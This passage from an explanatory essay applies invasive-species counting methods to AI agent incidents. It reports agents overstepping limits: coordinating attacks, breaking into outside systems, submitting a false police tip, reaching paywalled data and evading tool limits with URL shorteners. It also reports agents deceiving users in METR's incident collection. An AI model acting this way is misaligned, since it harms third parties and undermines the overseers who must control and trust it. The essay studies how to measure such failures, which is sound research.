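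The July transcripts show strategies failing and spreading in much the same way. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody left a message there. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, set up its own mailbox, and others used it. Eight hours after that, an agent set up a third, and within minutes another agent looked at it and copied the design. The copy eventually held 124 entries. If each invention is one introduction, the first died out and the second or third became established.

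Other strategies spread less widely. On 13 July some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had adopted signing, about 1.6% of all those that had used the board, whereas over 90% of active agents had adopted the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board and took up signing in greater numbers. By then the July population had largely collapsed if measured by the number of agents, but some of its strategies had arguably become established.

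Strategies are harder to count than agents. Two mailboxes with slightly different names could be one strategy or two, and there is no equivalent of a DNA test to settle it. Copies of one model may come up with the same idea without any contact, so similar behaviour doesn't prove that one agent learned from another. This matters for containment because cutting off communication stops an idea that spreads by messages but not one that each copy is likely to reinvent.

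The denominator, the number of introductions, is also hard to count. The empty mailbox is on record because its owner announced it and the investigators had the whole board. Agents must have considered many other plans that they never posted, and a strategy abandoned within one transcript is as easy to miss as any other failed introduction.

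## Counting deployment environments: Anthropic's 2026 report on unintended actions

OpenAI's agents could exchange messages and reach Hugging Face only because of how the company had set up its test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) has since described milder misbehaviour in many different settings. It covers cases in which Claude models did things on real websites and servers that the company had not intended. These cases raise the question of whether the setting is a better unit to count than the model or the running copy.

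### What Anthropic searched and found

Anthropic began the search in July 2026. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic first searched cybersecurity tests in which internet access should have been off, then tests in which access was deliberately on. Anthropic found nothing as severe as the break-ins it had disclosed separately, so it widened the search to less serious cases. 박정환's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists the models and settings for each of the four kinds of action.

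| Kind of action | Claude models named | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a server through a software flaw | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | DeepSearchQA, BrowseComp, LABBench2, in-house tests |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model | OSWorld, Odysseys, internal use |
| Reaching data that required a token or a fee | Mythos 5 | Humanity's Last Exam, internal use |
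| Getting around a tool's limits with URL shorteners | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others | Found internally and reported by one service's operator |

The cases involved at least five models and six named tests. Developers across the industry usually run web-search tests on the live internet, because a search for obscure facts is hard to imitate offline. In most cases Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

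Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact but, as Rijo points out, doesn't say how many cases it found, how many transcripts it searched or in what share of runs these actions occurred. Even if it published the number of cases, readers would need to know what it counted as one case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests led to 20 visa applications on a US government website, one in May and 19 in August. These are 20 failures if each submission counts separately, but one failed environment if they all came from the same test.

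### The false tip to Philadelphia police

More detail is public about one case because the police described it themselves. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the tip form. It claimed to recall someone who matched the killer's description, but the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

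The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

Every run of this test had the gap in its instructions, whichever page the model opened, which is a reason to count the whole test as one environment. If the web page were part of the definition, almost every run would have its own environment, and counting environments would amount to counting instances. It makes more sense to treat the choice of page as luck within one environment, like the weather in the week somebody releases a beetle.

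That luck also affects how much harm follows. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam on a site that Anthropic didn't control. On another site, the same action might have led a detective to try to interview a witness who didn't exist.

### Is the internet connection the common cause?

All these cases involved live internet access, although the models and tasks differed. Anthropic's immediate remedy also applied to the setting, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whichever model they used, until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The problem was not limited to Claude. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) compares the cases to those of OpenAI agents that broke into websites, some of them run by the Australian government, while looking for information.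 If the setting matters most for agents, as location did for alien birds, a new setting is closer to a new trial than another copy of the same model is.

However, the shared internet connection is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic was looking for unintended actions on real websites, which a model can't take without a connection, so the cases would have had this in common even if connected models worked around restrictions no more often than isolated ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* hints that isolated models do it too. In tests inside the company's sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems, models made use of several configuration errors but compromised nothing outside. So the connection may have more effect on who gets hurt when a model misbehaves than on how often it does.

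Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. Such instructions are part of the environment, but the company is also changing how it trains its models, because ambiguous tasks are common in ordinary use. That change doesn't fit an explanation based on the environment alone.

### Where one environment ends

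To count environments, a forecaster needs a rule for telling them apart. Each one can have an entry with five fields:

- **Organisation:** who runs the agents and can stop them.
- **Permissions:** what the agents may do, such as read email, submit forms or spend money.
- **Tools:** the browser, code editor or other software through which they act.
- **Network access:** which systems they can actually reach.
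- **Safeguards:** the monitoring, approvals and automatic blocks that apply to them.

Two deployments with the same entries count as one environment. A change to any field creates a new environment if it lets agents do something they couldn't do before or stops them from doing something they could. By this rule, Anthropic created new environments when it disconnected its tests, but installing a faster browser would not have created one.

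The entry for network access has to describe the actual connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A list of environments based on those instructions would have misclassified all four tests.

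The rule still leaves open how finely to divide environments. Suppose a laboratory runs 50 tests, 20 of them with live internet access, and agents take unintended actions on outside websites in 7 of those 20. The laboratory runs every test with two sets of tools, and in each of those 7 tests the unintended actions occur with only one set.

| What counts as one environment | Environments | With an unintended action | Rate |
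|---|---|---|---|
| Each test with each set of tools | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| Each test | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| Each test with internet access | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All tests with the same network access | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| The laboratory | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Merging all the connected tests hides the 13 in which nothing happened. Dividing them by tools is useful only if the tools affect the outcome. If they don't, the extra 50 environments mostly repeat the first 50, and the lower rate comes from the method of counting rather than the agents' behavior.

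The break-ins show the same problem with real numbers. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first count, which found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. But those incidents involved six runs, so the rate per run was twice as high. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The rate was then four in 481 million, or one in about 120 million, which is about 2,600 times lower than the first rate.

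The models had not become safer. Most of the added transcripts came from settings where a break-in was impossible or very unlikely, and a first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them. The rate among those is one in 2.3 million. Even that group is too broad, because a web address in a transcript doesn't prove that the model could reach it.

Surveys of whether companies use AI agents raise a similar difficulty, because they count companies, and one company may have a dozen deployment environments. Counting environments would require asking what each group of agents is allowed to do, what it can access and who checks it.

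### Different environments with the same parts

Environments are no more independent than copies are, because organisations build them from the same parts. The same outside partner built the tests in all four break-ins. Its work counts as several failures if counted by test, but as one if counted by supplier.

Shared tools have a similar effect. Several Claude models used free URL-shortening services to get around the same kind of limit on the length of web addresses. If a thousand companies installed the tool with that limit, their agents would all have the same reason to look for a way around it. Public tests can have this effect across developers. Two laboratories that run BrowseComp on the live web give their agents the same questions, and the agents may run into the same locked databases.

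The most important shared part is usually the model. Mythos 5 appears in three of the four groups in Anthropic's October report, and Anthropic also mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of the model. This could mean that Mythos 5 is unusually prone to work around restrictions, or only that people tested it more. In one experiment, Anthropic edited a transcript from a break-in to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so at least some of the risk moves with the model from one environment to another.

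### Pairing a model with an environment

A compromise is to count each combination of model and environment as one trial, much as the weed catalogue gives a control agent a separate entry for each country. Mythos 5 in a web-search test is one trial, Mythos 5 in a company's accounts department is another, and Opus 5 in the same department is a third.

Anthropic's published cases can't be counted this way with certainty. For the first kind of action, 박정환 lists two models and four settings, which could mean four to eight pairs. The second kind gives three to six pairs and the third gives two. Excluding the URL shorteners, between 9 and 16 pairs failed if these were the only models involved and all in-house tests count as one setting. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a failure rate, because the company hasn't published how many pairs had no problems.

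A complete record of model-environment pairs would help to show whether failures come from the model or the environment. Suppose five models each work in the same ten environments, and five of the 50 pairs fail. The environment is the likely cause if all five failures occur there, each with a different model, while the model is the likely cause if it accounts for all five failures across five environments. The failure rate is 10% in both cases, and a count of models or environments alone would show the difference less clearly.

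The comparison works best if every model runs in every environment. But a company may give its most capable model the hardest tasks and the widest permissions, and the model would then look dangerous partly because of where it was deployed. Bird researchers face the same problem when people introduce hardy species to mild places.

Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, and every run gives the pair another chance to fail. A record of pairs, like a record of releases, therefore has to include the amount of use.

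Pairs aren't independent either, but it is possible to allow for what they share. Let M be the number of models and E the number of environments, with every model running in every environment. Two pairs with the same model have outcomes that correlate at ρₘ, and two with the same environment correlate at ρₑ. Each pair shares its model with E − 1 others and its environment with M − 1 others. If pairs that share neither are independent, then:

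effective number of trials = ME / (1 + (E − 1)ρₘ + (M − 1)ρₑ)

For example, five models in a thousand environments make 5,000 pairs, but with ρₘ = 0.04 and ρₑ = 0.2, these are equivalent to only about 120 independent trials. Adding environments would hardly help, since the equivalent number of trials can't exceed M/ρₘ, or 125. Ten models in 500 environments also make 5,000 pairs, but these are equivalent to about 220 trials.

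Even pairs that share neither a model nor an environment could have correlated outcomes if they use the same cloud provider. If that correlation were 0.01, the 5,000 pairs in the first example would count as about 61 independent trials instead of 120. These correlations are invented for illustration, and the real ones could be higher or lower.

### METR's 44 incidents

Most public collections of AI incidents contain only failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

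Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests of the companies' models, 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but it included only the cases that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which would have added failures from settings unlike ordinary use.

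A forecaster can't use the count of 44 to compare companies or models. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta. Anthropic may have described more of its models' failures than the other companies did. Mythos Preview accounts for 13 of the incidents and Opus 4.7 for seven, but we can't tell whether Mythos Preview misbehaved more often without knowing how much people used each model.

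Percentages within the collection are also unreliable as estimates for all misbehaving agents. In 25 of the 44 cases (57%), an agent both exceeded its task and took some step to deceive. The share among all misbehaving agents could be much lower if METR favored deceptive cases because it found them more interesting. It could also be higher, since successful deception is harder to detect, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

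METR has asked companies to keep systematic logs of incidents and investigate the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, an investigation should establish which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Those details would identify the model-environment pair behind each incident. To calculate a rate, companies would also have to record the same details for deployments where nothing goes wrong, just as biologists record a beetle's release before they know whether it will survive.
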